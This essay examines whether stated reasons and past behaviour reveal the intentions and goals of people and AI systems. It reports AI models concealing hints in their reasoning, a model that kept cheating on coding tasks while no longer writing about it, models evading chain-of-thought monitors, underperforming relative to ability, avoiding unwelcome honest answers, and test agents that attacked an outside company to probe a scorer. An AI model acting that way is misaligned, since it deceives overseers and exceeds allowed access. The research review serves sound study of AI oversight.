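The better defence is that the trick supplies false evidence. Ordinarily, the photograph in a person's hand is the one she chose, and if she looks at it and says she liked the smile, she will often be right. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people made nearly the reverse mistake, confidently rejecting an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it by an incorrect action. People seem to work out what they chose partly from the result and partly from the action they took, and these usually agree.

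### Where people's reports are accurate

People do better when asked what they were weighing up. In five studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people chose between options that differed in several ways, as homes and films do, and then said how they thought they had chosen. The researchers used computer models to infer the process from the choices and compared it with what people said.

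A simple case shows how such a check can work. Suppose the traveller is choosing a flat and cares about only the rent and the walk to the station. Write the value she places on a flat as

$$V = -(\text{monthly rent}) - k \times (\text{minutes from the station})$$

where $k$ is the extra rent she would pay to save a minute. If she prefers a flat at £900, ten minutes away, to one at £800, 20 minutes away, then $k$ is more than £10. If she changes her mind when the second flat drops to £750, $k$ is less than £15. If she says that a minute is worth about £12 to her, her choices bear her out.

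Morris presents the results as a challenge to the classic view that people have limited insight into how they decide. I think both sides can be largely right, because they asked about different things. A person may know that she cares more about the walk than the rent without knowing that she also favours whichever flat she saw last. Knowing the right $k$ is also different from observing a calculation in her head. Several processes could produce the policy that the formula describes, and she might have learned her $k$ by noticing which flats she tends to like.

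### Saying what one will do

A traveller who says "I'll catch the 8.10 tomorrow" is announcing a decision, and she can do that without knowing what led her to it. We can test her statement by seeing whether she turns up for the train.

In *Intention–Behavior Relations*, Paschal Sheeran (2002) combined ten meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of existing research, covering 422 studies. The average correlation between what people intended and what they later did was 0.53, which means that intentions accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour. In a smaller set of studies of health behaviour, a median of 47 per cent of those who intended to act failed to do so, while only 7 per cent of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. A stated intention is therefore a useful but far from certain predictor of behaviour, and the lack of one is more reliable.

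People may also intend to do whatever they already do out of habit, in which case the correlation would exist even if intentions had no effect. Webb and Sheeran (2006) addressed this in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* by combining 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. An average change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention led to a change of 0.36 in behaviour. Intentions do seem to affect what people do, but behaviour changes considerably less than intentions do.

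People are more likely to act on their intentions when they say exactly when and where they will act. Sarah Milne, Sheila Orbell and Sheeran (2002) asked students about vigorous exercise over the following week. In the control group, 38 per cent exercised. A second group read about the risk of heart disease, which made them keener to exercise, but only 35 per cent did. A third group read the same material and also wrote down a time and place to exercise, and 91 per cent of them did so. Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of such if-then plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. The true effect may be smaller, because unsuccessful studies are less likely to be published.

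These plans are much like the card that reads "if the short route is closed, take the long one". The student decides in advance what to do and lets the situation trigger the action. This supports both Bratman's idea that a plan settles a question, so that people don't have to reopen it, and Suchman's point that circumstances guide the action when the time comes.

Even a prediction can act as a commitment. In a study by Steven Sherman (1980), callers asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity. Nearly half said they would. When a request came a few days later, 31 per cent of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not. The predictions greatly overstated what people were already disposed to do, but making them brought people's behaviour closer to what they had said.

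*Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites earlier findings that people shown a false outcome of their choice later came to prefer it. A person who invents reasons for liking a photograph she didn't choose may therefore end up liking it, so her explanation can predict her later preference even though it is wrong about her original choice.

### Giving reasons to other people

Suchman regarded plans partly as accounts that people give of their actions, and an account can be useful to the listener whether or not it describes what caused the action. The traveller's colleagues learn from her account that she had not overslept and that they might want to avoid the same road.

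A reason can make people more likely to agree to a small request even when it explains nothing. In a well-known experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) had someone ask to go ahead of people about to use a photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60 per cent agreed without a reason, 94 per cent agreed when the person said they were in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when the reason was only "because I have to make copies". For 20 pages, 24 per cent agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42 per cent agreed when they heard the real one. The study was small, but it fits the idea that giving a reason is partly a courtesy, and that people examine the reason itself when more depends on it.

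Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers also fits. If people explain themselves with causes that anyone in their culture would find plausible, others will easily follow their explanations. Such explanations would help people get along but would be little help in discovering a hidden cause. Other people's acceptance of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is true.

### What language models leave out

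Language models learn from text in which people explain themselves, so we might expect them to pick up the same habits. Lindsey and colleagues, who found rhyme planning inside a language model, also studied how it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model gave the schoolbook explanation of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens, which was nothing like the process the researchers had found.

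The chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before answering might reveal more than an explanation given afterwards. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When adding the hint switched a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

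The design is close to that of the detergent experiment, with the advantage that a model can answer the same question twice without remembering the first attempt. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a further experiment, researchers trained a model in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages describe only the models tested.

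Figures like these make a mention much more informative than silence. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a hint changed the answer. A model mentions a hint 25 per cent of the time when it has changed the answer and, to invent a number, 1 per cent of the time when it has not. If the model mentions the hint, the probability that it changed the answer rises to

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.01}\approx 0.96$$

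If the model doesn't mention it, the probability falls only to $0.75/(0.75+0.99)$, or about 0.43. With people, even a mention may be weak evidence. Nisbett and Wilson showed people a film while a power saw ran outside. The noise had no detectable effect on the viewers' ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of them said it had lowered their ratings.

### When the answer depends on the written steps

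A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but it can't solve every problem that way. A network passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, which limits how many sequential steps it can do before producing the next token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back.

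Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on this difference in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), distinguishing written reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. When they made a forbidden task hard enough to need written steps, models could hide what they were doing from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or training against the monitor. METR, which tests AI systems, reached a similar conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It replaced Anthropic's simple hints with ones that models had to work out in writing, and the models almost always revealed that they were using the hints.

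We can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. It rarely did on some sets of science questions, but often did on algebra problems. This test meets the same standard of evidence as altering a plan inside the Sokoban network. Where the answer follows the altered text, the written plan is part of the process that produces the behaviour, as a traveller's written directions are if she reads them at each corner.

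Written reasoning can be good evidence even when it is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) tested how well a monitor could detect properties of a model's behaviour across 24 environments. A monitor that read the reasoning generally did much better than one that was given only the actions and final answers, and longer reasoning usually made detection easier.

Stated reasons may become less reliable when they are rewarded for looking good. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote that it was going to. When they penalised it for writing this, it cheated less at first. With further training, it went back to cheating a great deal but no longer wrote that it intended to.

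## What calling a system an agent allows us to predict

An observer who cannot rely on what a system writes about its own plans can still look at what it has done. The usual reasoning is that its behaviour so far fits a certain goal, so it has that goal and will pursue it in conditions nobody has yet observed. Calling something an agent is useful because it allows this prediction about new conditions. We cannot predict from a record of the traveller's mornings alone what she will do on a road she has never walked. But the inference from behaviour to a particular goal is uncertain, because several goals may fit the same record.

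Suppose the traveller has caught the 8.10 every weekday for years. She may want to get to work on time, or she may want to sit with a friend who takes the same train. By Bayes's rule, an observer's odds between the two goals are

$$\frac{P(G_1\mid \text{past})}{P(G_2\mid \text{past})}=\frac{P(\text{past}\mid G_1)}{P(\text{past}\mid G_2)}\times\frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}$$

If both goals predict everything she has done equally well, the first factor on the right is 1. After a thousand mornings the observer's odds are the same as before the first, and he is no better at predicting what she will do when the friend takes a later train. If each goal gives its own train a probability of 90 per cent and the other train 10 per cent, her choice that morning will change the odds by a factor of nine.

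### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created the same ambiguity in the video game CoinRun, where a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a network by rewarding it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted its training equally well. When they moved the coin to random places, the network still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

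They call this goal misgeneralisation. A system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. They produced it in other games too:

| Game | Training | Change | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
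| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices to policies in a small grid. It assigned a 99.99 per cent probability of being an agent both to a policy that always walked to where its target used to be and to one that found the target wherever it was. It assigned 7 per cent to a policy that had memorised one path and got stuck when it started elsewhere. An observer can therefore correctly conclude, with near certainty, that a system is an agent and still mispredict where it will go.

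The CoinRun network might still have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right. To test this, the researchers let the character pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the network's critic, the part that estimates how much reward to expect, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Anyone who had looked inside the network for its goal and found the critic would have predicted that the character would stop there.

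Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the network much more likely to go for it later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make an agent seek it wherever it was. According to *CoinRun* (2023), another method achieved the same result by letting the agent continue learning in the changed levels without reward.

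These were small networks in simple games, and the researchers chose games in which two goals would lead to different behaviour. The experiments show that the inference from past behaviour can fail, but not how often. Even the original network reached the coin slightly more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, though this may only mean it was good at staying alive.

### Consistent answers from language models

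Nobody gives a language model a coin to collect, so researchers have looked for its goals in the choices it makes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, for many pairs and in both orders. They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers, allowing the utility of each outcome to vary randomly around a mean. The chance that a model chooses the first of two outcomes is then

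$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two means, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the first mean is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, like the preferences over Amsterdam, Brussels and Cologne. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. The utility functions also fitted the choices of larger models better. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied it would trade about ten American lives for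 one Japanese life. The researchers conclude that language models have developed value systems in a meaningful sense.

Consistency is weaker evidence of a goal than this suggests. Comparing city sizes in an atlas gives perfectly transitive answers, but an atlas has no goals. A model's consistent answers might similarly reflect how people in its training text tend to rank things. Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisive answers as a sign of complete preferences, but they told the models to answer only "A" or "B", and a forced choice can hide the gaps that Thornley describes.

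Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect anything else. They fitted utility functions to seven models, and the functions predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models, which could not see the promised outcome, judged which entry was better.

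Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. The models could do better work, since entries written after an appeal to make a real effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models also took some account of the sponsor, because their work got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, although the researchers had picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

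This does not prove that the models have no preferences. A conscientious translator may care a lot which charity gets the money and translate equally well for either. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. But the utility function predicts 94 per cent of answers to one kind of question and nothing about how hard a model works, so it is a poor basis for predicting what the model will do in general.

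A model's actual choices may be a better guide to its behaviour than its answers about hypothetical outcomes. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences estimated from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They avoided questions whose honest answers the user would not want to hear. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

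Wang and colleagues also report that models seek "leisure". The researchers let the models write freely, used a language model to compose questions that would elicit similar texts, and mixed these with real questions from the website Quora. Nearly every model preferred the composed questions. But these were the only questions in the main set written by a language model. The same study found that models prefer well-written questions, so they may have been choosing a familiar style of prose.

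Consistency in one kind of answer may not carry over to another, which limits how widely any one utility function applies. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge how much a person would pay for various things. The difference between the prices of two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them, but the models' answers did not fit this pattern. These judgements were about somebody else's preferences, so they do not contradict the findings about models' own choices.

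Everitt and colleagues gave each model a goal, so they did not have to infer one. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did worse than their measured abilities would have allowed, and encouragement made only a moderate difference. So even someone who sets a model's goal will overestimate how well it does if they assume it uses all its abilities to reach that goal. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better relative to their abilities.

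### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

When a system does something its designers did not intend, an observer may suspect that it has a goal of its own. That explanation works only if the system tends to go wrong in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether language models do, using a standard way of dividing up error:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

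Suppose two travellers mean to reach the platform at eight. One is ten minutes late every day. The other is ten minutes late on half the days and ten minutes early on the rest. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first traveller's error is all bias, so her incoherence is 0, and someone might guess that she is really aiming for ten past eight. The second traveller's error is all variance, so her incoherence is 1, and no other target explains her behaviour better than eight.

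The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family the same tasks at least 30 times each, including science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Variance also made up a larger share of the error in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their mistakes were as inconsistent or slightly more so.

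In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

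In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM disputes this inference on the grounds that the measure reflects the composition of the error and not its size. A model that rarely goes wrong is almost perfectly "incoherent" if its few mistakes are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. He also points out that in another family of models, Gemma 3, larger models were more consistent on four of the five groups of questions. Consistent mistakes also need not come from a goal. A small network that cannot follow the path downhill will keep ending up in the wrong place without preferring it.

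In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Another researcher defended the main result, calling the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors extremely robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but doubts that it reveals anything about the models. A long chain of reasoning may be able to make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one, whoever does the reasoning. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure mixes at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

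The modest version of the finding still holds. The same model often fails at the same hard task in different ways, so an observer who infers a goal from a single failure may be explaining an accident. The finding is much less reassuring about hidden goals. RobertM complained that the paper assumes models don't scheme against their developers, and one of the researchers answered that scheming would show up as bias, meaning consistent mistakes. But a model that pursued its goal only when it wasn't being tested would not show that bias.

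### Whether the argument needs a single goal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks predictions that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity rest on a mistaken and unstated assumption about agency, namely that a model pursues one narrow goal and chooses its actions only for their consequences. His company's researchers have found that models are far more psychologically complex. He still takes the danger seriously and accepts that models might come to seek power, though less inevitably. But he distrusts tidy arguments about how systems will behave in millions of situations, because experience has so often contradicted them.

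His critics reply that the argument doesn't depend on a system having a single goal. Omohundro and Bostrom listed things that are useful for almost any purpose, and money is as useful to a person with ten goals as to a person with one. The critics say the same reasoning explains much about markets, games and computer security. They add that an AI system with no tendency to acquire things that are useful for most purposes would not be capable enough for the most ambitious jobs people have in mind, and that if someone did build a very capable system without that tendency, someone else could build a stronger one that had it.

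A defender of Amodei's position distinguished having an incentive from acting on it. Suppose a programming agent has to write some software. It might understand that seizing more computers would raise the chance of finishing, but still just write the code, because training has shaped it to do the things that produce good code and not to maximise the probability that the software will exist. Many people can follow an argument for doing something drastic, find no fault in it, and feel no urge to do it. Experts often see the right move without comparing consequences. The defender granted that people also reason about consequences, and that putting humans on the Moon required it. The critic was not persuaded, and said that the place to learn about such reasoning is where competition is fierce and the rewards for success are large.

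The critics are right about the logic. Free information never makes a planner worse off, whatever its utility function, so the result applies to each of a system's goals separately. But this only shows what would be useful to a system. To predict that a particular system will go after money or computers, we also need to know that it chooses actions by comparing their consequences, and that it considers a wide enough range of actions to include acquiring them. The experiments on chess and rhyme found real planning, but it was inconsistent and mostly short-range. Those experiments mainly used small or older models, and developers are now training systems to complete much longer tasks. Designers could also deliberately build systems that fit the simple picture, as Flint feared.

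### When familiar behaviour runs out

The dispute about power-seeking concerns situations that no AI system has yet been in, where the intentional stance is weakest. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) follows Dennett in explaining agency by the success of that stance, and denies that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, mostly agreed, but saw a problem for the worry that an AI system will do something new and catastrophic because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" means only that treating the system as rational has predicted its behaviour well so far, calling it an agent gives us no reason to expect the predictions to stay good in circumstances that include human extinction. Shah said the argument for this worry needs something else, such as details of the mechanism, measured trends, or an account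 of what kinds of solution training tends to find.

jbkjr answered that one can demand more of the intentional stance and accept a description of a system's goals only if it also works in new conditions. To build such a description, an observer would want it to match the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible. This still leaves the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by an agent, and Shah agreed. The concession is larger than it looks, though. Nobody can check in advance that a description works in conditions that have not arisen, so the confidence has to come from the evidence Shah asked for. For CoinRun, that means knowing where the coin was during training. Calling the network an agent adds nothing to that knowledge, except a convenient way to state the prediction.

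The goal an observer attributes to an agent can change which remedy they expect to work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Both goals fit a system that is trying to get a high score. But publishing the scoring rules should remove most of the reason to attack only if the agents wanted to understand the scorer. A third possibility is that neither goal would outlast the test, and that training had left the agents with a habit of probing whatever test they were in.

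Describing the incident in more detail would probably not settle whether a goal or a habit explains it. It would help more to state the habit as a rival hypothesis and test its predictions against the goal's. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness compares a goal with random guessing, which is too weak a rival because almost any regular behaviour can beat it. For a language model, a fairer rival might be that it does what it usually did in training when the prompt looked similar. If that predicts the model's choices as well as the goal does, we do not yet have reason to rely on the goal to predict its choices in new conditions.

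The observer then needs conditions in which the goal and the rival explanation predict different choices. To test the report that models seek leisure, someone could have a language model rewrite the Quora questions in its own style without changing what they ask. If the models choose questions for their familiar prose, the rewritten questions should become about as popular as the leisure ones. If they choose based on what they will write about, the leisure questions should remain more popular. More choices between the original questions would add precision but would not help distinguish the two explanations.

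It is also important to say beforehand which result would count against the goal, because almost any goal can be defended afterwards by attributing beliefs or mistakes to the system. Someone who thought the CoinRun network wanted the coin could say that it believed the coin was still at the end of the level, or that it failed to recognise a coin anywhere else. Langosco and colleagues made their own idea, that the character was trying to go right, harder to defend this way when they made the wall permeable. They would have had to give up that idea if the character had stopped there, or had gone through and come back.
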